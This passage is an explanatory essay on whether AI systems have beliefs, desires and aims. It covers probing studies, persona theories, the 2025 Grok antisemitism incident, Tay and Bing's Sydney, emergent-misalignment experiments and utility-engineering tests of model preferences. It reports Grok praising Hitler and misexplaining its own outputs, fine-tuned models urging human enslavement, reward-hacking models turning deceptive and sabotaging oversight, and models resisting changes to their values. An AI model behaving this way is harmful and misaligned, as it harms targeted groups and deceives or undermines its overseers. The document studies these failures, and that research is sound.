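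### Bare chatbots

A chatbot without a memory stream has no file in which to look up its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein look instead at its activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. They take five conditions from theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

- The activations carry information about the world.
- They affect what the model produces.
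- The model reasons with them roughly as everyday psychology would lead us to expect.
- Relations among the activations mirror relations among the things they represent, as researchers have found for colors and directions.
- A process of selection, here training, shaped them to do this.

One of their main examples is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but most of the moves it produced were legal. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position from the model's activations alone. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. The model also did not rely on memorized games. When the researchers left every game that started with one of Othello's four possible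 first moves out of the training data, the model played just as well in those games.

This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board, but not that it wants anything, since a program can represent every legal move without caring who wins. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that representation is not enough. They also examine whether chatbots have stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence inconclusive.

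Some of the evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that an older version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously played the responder. A later version did not change its offers, but it asked for less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that chatbots can adjust a strategy to other players. The evidence is modest, because the model receives the text of the first game when it plays the second, and that text may simply make a more generous continuation more likely.

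They do not think it matters much that a chatbot can act only by producing text, because we can imagine a person who lives entirely through text and still has beliefs and desires. They also argue that even if beliefs must be open to revision, fixed weights don't rule them out, because a chatbot can take in corrections during a conversation.

They consider instability the most serious objection. A small change in wording can make a chatbot behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to one goal. They offer two replies. One is that every conversation creates a new agent, so the agent playing chess in one conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poem the chatbot wrote in an earlier one. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that the chatbot sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

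On the first reply, the model has desires, but they last only as long as a conversation. The second reply risks explaining too much, because almost anything a chatbot writes might please someone. Researchers can test it only if they can find out what a model believes without relying on what it says, or can describe an output that the supposed goal rules out. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest changing the prompts in strategic games to see whether models keep the same strategies. Experiments that make models choose between outcomes test for stable preferences more directly.

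Coding agents provide stronger evidence than a two-player game, because they keep working toward a result over many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein share Cossette-Lefebvre's doubt about goals that come from outside, but someone can want a goal that another person set, as a builder wants the roof to stay on a client's house. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current post-training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. This objection matters more, because if a system drops its goal when someone rephrases the task, there is little reason to think it wanted that goal.

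### Playing a part

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues offered another explanation of this instability. As *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarizes their view, a chatbot is best understood as playing a role, and we should not attribute mental states to it as we do to people. An actor who plays Macbeth speaks of killing the king without wanting anyone dead. Similarly, a chatbot that says it is afraid of being switched off may be continuing the conversation as a frightened robot in a story would. On this view, the instability arises because changing the prompt changes the role.

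Marks and colleagues developed a related idea in 2026, the Persona Selection Model. Working out what sort of person wrote a text helps to predict its next word. A model trained to make such predictions therefore keeps identifying the persona that best fits the context, and writes as that persona would.

The role-play view is a useful warning for anyone who reads a threatening message from a chatbot. Models learn from text that contains many stories about machines turning on their makers, so a model can produce such a message without having the aim it expresses. But the comparison with an actor is incomplete. The man who plays Macbeth has beliefs and desires of his own, such as wanting to remember his lines. If a model has nothing comparable behind the role, it isn't much like an actor, and if it does have something comparable, we need to ask what that is.

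A language model playing a hacker can delete real files if it is connected to a real server. This makes the role-play dangerous, but the deletion doesn't show that the model wanted the files gone.

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a model that plays a role from one that has realized it. Suppose an AI agent plays a careful bookkeeper for a month. It checks the figures and corrects its own mistakes, even when a user tries to hurry it. A functionalist would find it hard to name anything the agent lacks that a careful bookkeeper has, at least for bookkeeping. There is much less reason to think a model has realized a character that appears for three sentences in reply to an odd prompt.

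### The model or the character?

If there is an agent in Smallville, it could be the language model or one of the characters. A single model produced all the characters. Sam wanted to be mayor, while Tom told Isabella that he disliked Sam and thought him out of touch. If the model had every character's desires, it would want Sam both to win and to lose. It makes more sense to attribute Sam's ambition to Sam, meaning the model together with his memory stream and the program that connects them.

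The view that the memory stream makes Isabella who she is also has a difficulty. It implies that she would survive if the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with another model overnight, even if she was rude the next morning and no longer agreed to everything.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) rejects most characters as candidates for minds because they are "too fleeting, too numerous, and too shallow". It favors personas, which it defines as stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that we can recognize again. After post-training, the helpful assistant has a special status among a model's personas. Even this persona is not completely stable, since users can sometimes make a chatbot drop it.

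That leaves the question of how many assistants there are. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two answers that Beckmann and Butlin compare. On the instance-persona view, the candidate is one stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to a persona. On the model-persona view, it is all the stretches in which the same model keeps to the same persona, taken together. The garden shop's chatbot, for example, told one customer to repot her fern and told another not to. These were two candidates giving different advice on the instance-persona view, but one candidate contradicting itself on the model-persona view. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary and do not claim to have settled the matter.

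*This Is So Claude!* also gives a longer list of things an AI "self" could be, including the weights, a line of successive models, and a collective. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents made it a practical question whether a group of runs can be an agent.

Whether we treat the model or the character it plays as the agent affects what it means for a chatbot to act against its makers' intentions. If a user talks a chatbot out of its assistant persona and it starts insulting people, the model has switched to a persona its makers did not want, but the assistant persona they trained has not rebelled. To show that the model itself had an aim, researchers would need to find one that persists whichever character it plays. Smallville's characters were generally too cooperative with one another, not only in Isabella's case. This suggests that the trait comes from the model, though a habit of agreeing does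 not amount to an aim.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to measure beliefs without relying on what a model says about itself. (This is Ariel Goldstein, not the philosopher Simon Goldstein who co-wrote the two papers above.) They tested Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. They define a belief as a representation that emerges inside the model in response to a prompt, and an action as the final answer the model gives after some written reasoning.

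In a typical question, the prompt cites an encyclopedia for a false claim, such as that Fiat made a car that Nissan made, and then asks who made it. While the model reasons, the researchers copy its activations at many points and insert each of them into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to describe something. If the description mentions Nissan, they count Nissan as present at that point. The "dominance" of a belief is the share of points at which it is present:

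D(b) = (number of points where b is present) / (number of points tested)

They then subtract the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one. A positive result means that the true answer was more prominent in the model's reasoning. The medians for factual questions were as follows:

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
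| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Merely mentioning the false answer had a much smaller effect than claiming it was true, and a claim from an encyclopedia had more effect than one from Reddit. The pattern was similar but weaker in a second task, in which the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to.

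To test whether these representations cause the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the one the model had not chosen. This shifted the gap between the two answers' scores in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 percent by chance. A case could count as a success even if the model did not change its answer.

The researchers also tested whether a model can monitor its own beliefs. They showed it 30 examples labeled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant a belief had been, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new ones. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma was right 39 to 48 percent of the time. Llama was right 46 to 54 percent of the time on the factual questions but did no better than chance on pronouns. When the researchers inserted the false answer into Gemma's activations during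 factual questions and left the text unchanged, Gemma gave that answer the highest label 47 percent of the time, up from 17 percent.

The study is good evidence that something inside these models varies with how trustworthy a claim appears and helps produce their answers, but it is weaker evidence of belief. A juror can keep the defendant's story in mind throughout a trial without believing it. Similarly, the measure cannot easily distinguish a model that has come to accept that Fiat made the car from one that is preparing to say so because the prompt told it to, and the role-play objection depends on that distinction.

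The study also does not test for desires, which Davidson's account requires, and the only actions it examines are answers to questions. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how the models use self-monitoring to update their beliefs. They took their test from a list of possible indicators of consciousness, but they stress that passing it does not prove that a model is conscious.

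### Five dimensions

Most of these disputes ask whether a system has beliefs and desires, yes or no. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes describing a system by a profile on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. At a minimum, there are states that the system seeks out in many situations and restores after a disturbance, so that attributing goals to it helps us predict or control it. At a higher level, it calculates which action will lead to the most valuable outcome and doesn't simply repeat what has worked before.
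- Autonomy. The system starts to act without anyone activating it. A high score also requires autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, which depends on learning.
- Efficacy. It affects the world directly, without a person who carries out its suggestions. Effects on a virtual world count for less.
- Planning. It has learned that some results are worth having because they make others possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
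- Intentionality. It acts for reasons, which Dung takes to involve having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

Dung holds that language models without added tools lack both autonomy and efficacy. Applied to a thermostat, a bare chatbot and a Smallville character, his criteria give roughly these profiles:

| Dimension | Thermostat | Bare chatbot | Smallville character |
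|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | Some, mainly producing suitable text | Clear within the game |
| Autonomy | Minimal, with no learning | None, since it waits for a message | Some, since it starts its own day and builds up memories |
| Efficacy | Direct, but only on heating | None | Low, since the town is virtual |
| Planning | None | Mostly within one conversation | A day or two ahead |
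| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Disputed |

The last row is disputed for different reasons in the two cases. The chatbot's activations may not amount to beliefs at all. The character's stored sentences combine with one another and change with new information, as Dung requires of beliefs, but the character shows little sign of examining its reasons. When the program concludes that Klaus is dedicated to his research, it cites the memories that support the conclusion but does not evaluate whether the research is worthwhile.

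Dung ranks one system above another only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the character has more agency than the chatbot, but neither ranks above the thermostat, because the thermostat heats a real room. An AI agent that orders stock for a warehouse would have much the same profile as the character, except that its orders result in real deliveries.

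The profile gives more detail than a yes or no, but it still depends on an initial judgment about whether a system has goals. Dung thinks that a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to score on any of the other dimensions. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has goals, since there is no state that it keeps seeking out. A thermostat passes this part of the test because it keeps restoring a temperature, but anyone who knows how the switch works can predict what it will do without mentioning goals. If we decide that talk of goals adds nothing to our understanding of a thermostat, it scores zero on every dimension, although it still turns on the heat by itself.

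Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, also treat agency as a space with several dimensions, in their case seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Much of this overlaps with Dung's list, but Chai and Railton have no separate dimension for direct effect on the world, and they place self-reflection among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. They are also more willing than Dung to attribute agency to simple systems. They grant a motion-sensitive light switch a little of the most basic dimension. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to settle has a somewhat higher profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

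They put more weight on learning than Dung does. For them, an agent's action is also an experiment, because the agent expects a certain result and can revise that expectation if it is wrong. Smallville's characters do poorly by this standard. They remembered what happened, but the program had no separate step for comparing it with what they had expected. Some walked into shops after closing time, and Park and colleagues suggest fixing this by changing the descriptions of places, not by having the characters learn from the mistake.

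Chai and Railton say that people still set the end goals of most AI systems, while the systems form their own subgoals and plans. They see this division as a practical arrangement rather than part of agency itself, since people and other animals revise their end goals. The division also makes AI agents useful, because a passenger in a driverless taxi wants to name the destination, not every turn. A system can therefore choose steps its makers didn't want, even while pursuing exactly the end goal they gave it.

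## Grok in July 2025: posts the maker disowned and the instructions behind them

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to people on the social network X when they tag its account. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies. xAI apologized and said it had not intended such posts, but traced them to instructions the company itself had supplied. Those instructions make this a less clear case of a chatbot acting against its makers' intentions than it first appears.

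The posts began after a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name mocked children who had died in floods in Texas. According to CBS News, Grok named the wrong person as the culprit and used the surname to make an antisemitic generalization. When a user asked which historical figure would deal with the problem best, Grok answered Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that Grok approved of measures from the Holocaust in another reply and called itself "MechaHitler". In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

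In several replies, Grok conceded that it had the wrong person, then resumed its antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. That evening, a post on its account attributed the praise of Hitler to "an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. This explanation was wrong, since xAI later said that the language model was not involved in the problem. As this example shows, a chatbot's answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" may reveal little about what produced its earlier output.

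### The lines that xAI blamed

The page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's statement. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software around the model added a set of retired instructions. xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, a little over 16 hours later. It said its other services, which also ran on Grok models, had not been affected.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see what depended on it. It blamed three of the added instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third called for replies "just like a human" that kept the conversation engaging.

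xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech earlier in a thread. If the posts above were extremist, a reply in the same tone would be extremist too. Musk had given a shorter version on July 9, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

Ablation, or removing lines from the instructions to see whether the replies change, is a good way to test this explanation. But xAI did not publish how often the bad replies appeared with and without each line, and it had an interest in finding a cause it could delete.

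Outside evidence supports the general claim that Grok's instructions can change its answers a great deal. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that journalists put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, changes to the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the instructions did not override everything the model had learned. Grok's business version, which did not have these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

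The journalists' test also points to an instruction missing from xAI's statement. Over the weekend of July 4, xAI had changed Grok's published system prompt to instruct it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the prompt required such claims to be substantiated. The Decoder links the Hitler posts to this instruction, whereas xAI blamed the retired lines. Both may have contributed. The retired lines had presumably been in use before, and xAI did not explain why they had not caused the same trouble then.

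### Which intention the posts breached

The posts followed some of xAI's written instructions and broke others. They were offensive and matched the tone of the threads. But the added instructions also called for neutrality and for making it clear when Grok was guessing, and Grok had accused the wrong person. The posts also broke the published requirement to substantiate politically incorrect claims.

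If xAI's account is right, nobody there had decided that the retired lines should apply on July 8, so a written instruction can be in force without expressing what anyone currently wants. Earlier in 2025, xAI had blamed its employees for other changes. Czopek reports that in February an engineer said a colleague had added an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other subjects, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. According to xAI, the instruction in each case expressed one employee's intention, not the company's.

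xAI's stated intention was for Grok to give "helpful and truthful responses", and the posts clearly breached that. They also breached the unstated purpose of having a chatbot that does not praise Hitler. xAI's conduct is evidence that it had this purpose, because it shut down its own product. Outsiders know much less about the training signal.

Still, xAI wanted Grok to offend some people. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. On July 15, a week after the Hitler posts, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. A manager who tells a salesman to be blunt and match the customer's tone relies on him to understand, without being told, that he shouldn't praise Hitler to a neo-Nazi. xAI relied on Grok in much the same way, and its added instructions didn't limit whom Grok could offend.

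None of this suggests that Grok decided to defy xAI. The company says the trouble began when it added the instructions and that deleting them removed the cause, with no change to the model. If the model had an antisemitic aim of its own, we would expect some sign of it in xAI's other services, or in threads where nobody had set a hostile tone. Grok also alternated between apologies and further abuse, which fits a system that adapts to the latest message better than one with a settled purpose.

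Grok could still be an agent even though it was following instructions. The instructions only remove the reason for thinking that it acted on an aim opposed to its maker's.

### What the instructions leave unexplained

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A newspaper columnist could follow all of them and write rude, entertaining replies without being antisemitic. Something else must explain why permission to offend led to Nazism in particular.

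Users were partly responsible, since they asked leading questions and a troll started the thread. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any such prompting. Some of the behavior also predated the update. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) describes a July 5 post that repeated an antisemitic trope about Hollywood, two days before the retired lines came back.

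The instructions probably worked partly by bringing out a leaning Grok already had, as an employee might reveal his prejudices once his boss tells him to speak freely, because xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X, where such material is common. But a leaning in this sense is a tendency to produce certain text under certain conditions, and it need not include wanting anything to happen to anyone.

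The name "MechaHitler" came up again after xAI released a newer model, Grok 4. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and sometimes found the meme about its predecessor. When users asked what it thought, it searched for the views of xAI or Musk in order to match them. xAI corrected both behaviors. In the second case, Grok 4 departed from xAI's intentions by agreeing with the company more than it wanted.

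### Two earlier chatbots

Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong mainly because of its users. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls that less than 24 hours after Tay's release on Twitter in 2016, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft took it down, blamed a coordinated attack and admitted it had not prepared for it. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it repeated their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. When Tay only repeated a phrase, the words were the user's. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay later generated such posts itself. If it had learned them from its attackers, their intentions still explain most of what it wrote.

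Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft opened to testers in February 2023, changed character in long conversations. In a conversation of about two hours with the journalist Kevin Roose, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had invited it to describe a hidden side of itself, but he had not asked it to say it loved him, and he tried to change the subject. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. Each reply also became part of the text the model used to write the next one, so a small shift in character could grow. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges, which was a sensible remedy for drift but would do little about a chatbot that had the same aim in every conversation.

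### Hostile answers from a model trained on insecure code

Instructions, users and long conversations all add to the text that a model receives. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers also produced a hostile chatbot by training it on something that seemed unrelated to hostility. They first reported the experiment in February 2025.

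The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with a reply that consisted only of code with a security flaw, and neither mentioned security. As the researchers expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks.

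They then asked it eight questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. The researchers sampled many answers at temperature 1 and had another copy of GPT-4o score each for harm from 0 to 100, leaving out incoherent ones. They also trained models on other examples for comparison:

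| Additional training | Hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code without comment | 20% |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but for users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model became more willing to comply |

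The comparison with the class is the most informative because the code is the same and only the request differs, so insecure code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the replies seem to express. Someone who gives a trusting beginner insecure code without warning is careless or malicious, but someone who gives it to a teacher on request is neither. A model that learns to predict the code a careless or malicious person would give may also learn to write other things that such a person would write.

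In a second experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. Many of the numbers it produced had unpleasant associations, such as 666. The researchers then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these lists. The fine-tuned model also gave hostile answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. The code models also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code.

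The rate also depends on the model. It was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

OpenAI made GPT-4o, but the researchers who trained it further were also its makers. Nobody had told the model to be hostile, and no user had steered it. The case resembles a gap between what makers reward and what they want, but it does not quite fit, because training never rewarded the hostile answers, which were a by-product of learning something else. This adds a sixth possibility to the five kinds of departure, and it does not require the model to have an aim.

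### Where the character comes from

OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) began by showing that the effect was not limited to code, because models trained on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also became hostile in general. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

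They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can recognize. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training. They tested these by steering the model, which means adding a feature directly to its activations:

h′ = h + λd

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the network, d is the feature's direction, and λ is the strength of the change. Several features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers when λ was positive, and made the retrained models behave better when it was negative. The strongest was one the researchers called a "toxic persona".

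These experiments test causes, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation would be. But people chose the name "toxic persona" after looking at texts that activated the feature, and the equation would work the same under any other name. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes such explanations for relying on complicated manipulations that researchers define subjectively.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. It became misaligned too, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a complete malicious reply. This suggests that the training brought out a character the model could already produce. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

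In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced such features to their likely source. Steering individual features in four other models led to misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the same explanation, reporting that blocking the relevant directions during training kept the effect from returning on a second pass through the data.

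A rival explanation, suggested by the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. This may explain part of the effect, since Vetter and colleagues found that bad training also weakened features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. It cannot explain all of it, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a model that had no post-training, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

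The stability of the effect is also in some doubt. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery but traces it largely to a difference in the length of the replies. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behavior. The 200 examples may have worked for a reason other than reply length, but other quick recoveries need to be checked for the same length difference.

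This research may explain what xAI's instructions do not. If a model has learned from the web that certain traits go together, a prompt that calls for a provocative character may also bring out the traits the model associates with it. Wang and colleagues studied OpenAI's models, not Grok, so this is only a plausible guess about the July posts.

### Does an unintended character amount to an aim?

A character, in this sense, is a tendency to answer many different questions as a certain sort of person would, whereas an aim is directed at an outcome. In people the two often go together, because a cruel person usually wants someone to suffer. But a language model can have a character without the matching aim. It can write a cruel sentence because the sentence fits the character, and then write nothing that would help cause suffering.

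Betley and colleagues describe the hostile answers as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". Their results support this, because the bank robbery, the praise of Nazis and the enslavement of humanity serve no common purpose. A system that meant to seize power, and understood how people would react, would also have good reason to hide that aim rather than reveal it to one questioner in five.

Eight questions with separate answers are a poor test for an aim, though, because they give the model no chance to work towards one. Some results are also harder to dismiss. Betley and colleagues found that the models trained on insecure code were more willing to deceive. Wang and colleagues found that models which had learned to exploit loopholes in real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not hostile in general. Deception and sabotage can serve a purpose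 in a way that praising a dictator in reply to a harmless question does not.

An unintended character can do damage without having an aim, just as a model playing a hacker can. If the character kept finding new ways to do harm when people blocked the old ones, that would be stronger evidence of an aim, but the experiments on insecure code have not shown this. They show that makers can change a model's character by accident, even with training examples that contain no hostile words.

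## Forced choices and block towers: testing whether a model has aims

A model can have a hostile character without wanting anything, so researchers need other tests to find out whether it has aims. In some tests, they make the model choose between outcomes many times and check whether its choices are consistent with one another. In others, they give the model a goal and measure how much of its ability it uses to reach that goal.

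### A scale fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the models would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In most of the experiments, they asked each question ten times and in both orders.

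Suppose the outcomes are a kayak, a horse and a cloud storage account, and two invented models choose as follows:

| Choice | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak or horse | Kayak | Kayak |
| Horse or storage | Horse | Horse |
| Kayak or storage | Kayak | Storage |

A utility scale gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The first model's choices fit the numbers 3, 2 and 1. No numbers fit the second model's choices, because the kayak would have to score higher than the horse, the horse higher than the storage, and the storage higher than the kayak. Someone who really had these circular preferences might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the kayak they started with.

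The three questions can be answered in eight ways, two of which are circular, so tossing coins would produce a circle 25 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that, for the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the triples they sampled were circular, and that more capable models had fewer circles.

Since a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, the researchers gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number:

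P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is the outcome's average utility, σ² is how much its utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. For example, suppose the kayak, horse and storage have averages of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the horse 84 percent of the time and over the storage 98 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the scale to some pairs and tested its predictions on others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and a simple probe could recover the utilities from those models' activations.

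This is more order than many people expected, but coherence is a weak test of whether a model has aims. A program that always picked the longer of two descriptions would, barring ties, never make circular choices, and a utility scale would fit its choices perfectly. It matters more which outcomes a model prefers and whether those preferences affect anything else it does.

### Preferences nobody asked for

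Mazeika and colleagues also asked about different numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b differ by country. The researchers calculated an exchange rate between two countries by finding the numbers of lives at which their curves had the same utility. GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

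Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to having their values changed, but they were also more opposed to gaining power by force, so values did not simply get worse with size.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted GPT-4o to rank nationalities this way. The ranking conflicts with any purpose the company might plausibly have had but not stated, and it didn't come from instructions by a user or in a system prompt. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the training text is largely responsible, because models from different companies learned from much of the same text and the larger models had more similar preferences. An unwanted ranking could therefore be a by-product of training, like the hostile answers of the models trained on insecure code. It would count as an aim only if it also led the model to act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

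The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the preferences don't depend entirely on the "A" or "B" format, although the models were still only answering questions.

### Order, wording and forced answers

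The order of the options can affect the result. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has no other way to do so. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a fixed habit of answering "A" that gives way only to a strong preference would produce the same pattern without expressing anything. The researchers averaged over both orders, which ranks the car and the $3,000 equally under either explanation.

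GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's rankings stayed much the same when the researchers presented the questions differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels on the options and placed questions after long passages about software.

However, these changes leave the choice itself the same. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) also changed the situation, for example by comparing a general question about sacrificing one life to save five with a scenario in which the model controls a trolley. Later researchers objected that the scenario was still hypothetical, so the model's answer did not show what it would do when its choice had consequences.

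Forcing an answer can also create the appearance of a preference. A person who has to choose between a kayak and a horse will name one, even if she wants neither. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore added "Equal" and "Depends" as possible answers to its moral dilemmas. It excluded these answers when ranking the model's values and reported their frequency separately. This is sensible, because a model that usually answers "Depends" should not receive a complete ranking based on the few times it picked a side.

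A model may also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested every pair of items in several datasets, with the items in both orders, four wordings and random labels. It found that several rankings predict the choices better than one. If so, a single utility scale may average over rankings that belong to different circumstances, or perhaps to different characters the model can play.

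### A better kayak

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test of coherence. If you would rather have a kayak than a horse, you should normally prefer a better kayak to the same horse. Choosing the horse instead would suggest that your first choice didn't reflect a stable preference for kayaks.

The researchers took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They called each set of seven a ladder. People and another language model checked that the versions were in a sensible order. The researchers then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and calculated how often the model chose it. A series of seven results passed if the rate never fell from one version to the next:

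p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, some of them both with and without written reasoning. On average, only 59.5 percent of the series passed. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so confusion about the ladders does not explain the failures.

In this test, a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 is enough to fail a series that otherwise rises steadily. But a series passes if all seven results are the same, so a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score, because every version would win exactly half the time. A flat series is sometimes reasonable, since saving a life should beat a kayak whatever the exact circumstances. Even so, a high pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model's results rise. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent, but the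 lowest share of series with a clear upward trend, 58.0 percent.

The study is stronger evidence against perfectly ordered preferences than against preferences in general. A model's choices usually moved in the expected direction, and knowing which version it had seen helped predict choices the researchers had set aside. The results were most orderly for questions about life and species, and least orderly for questions about religion and personal freedom. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

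Larger models were not always more coherent. With reasoning off, 25.3 percent of series passed for the smallest version of GPT-5.4, 54.1 percent for the middle one and 41.3 percent for the largest. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

### Making models do what they choose

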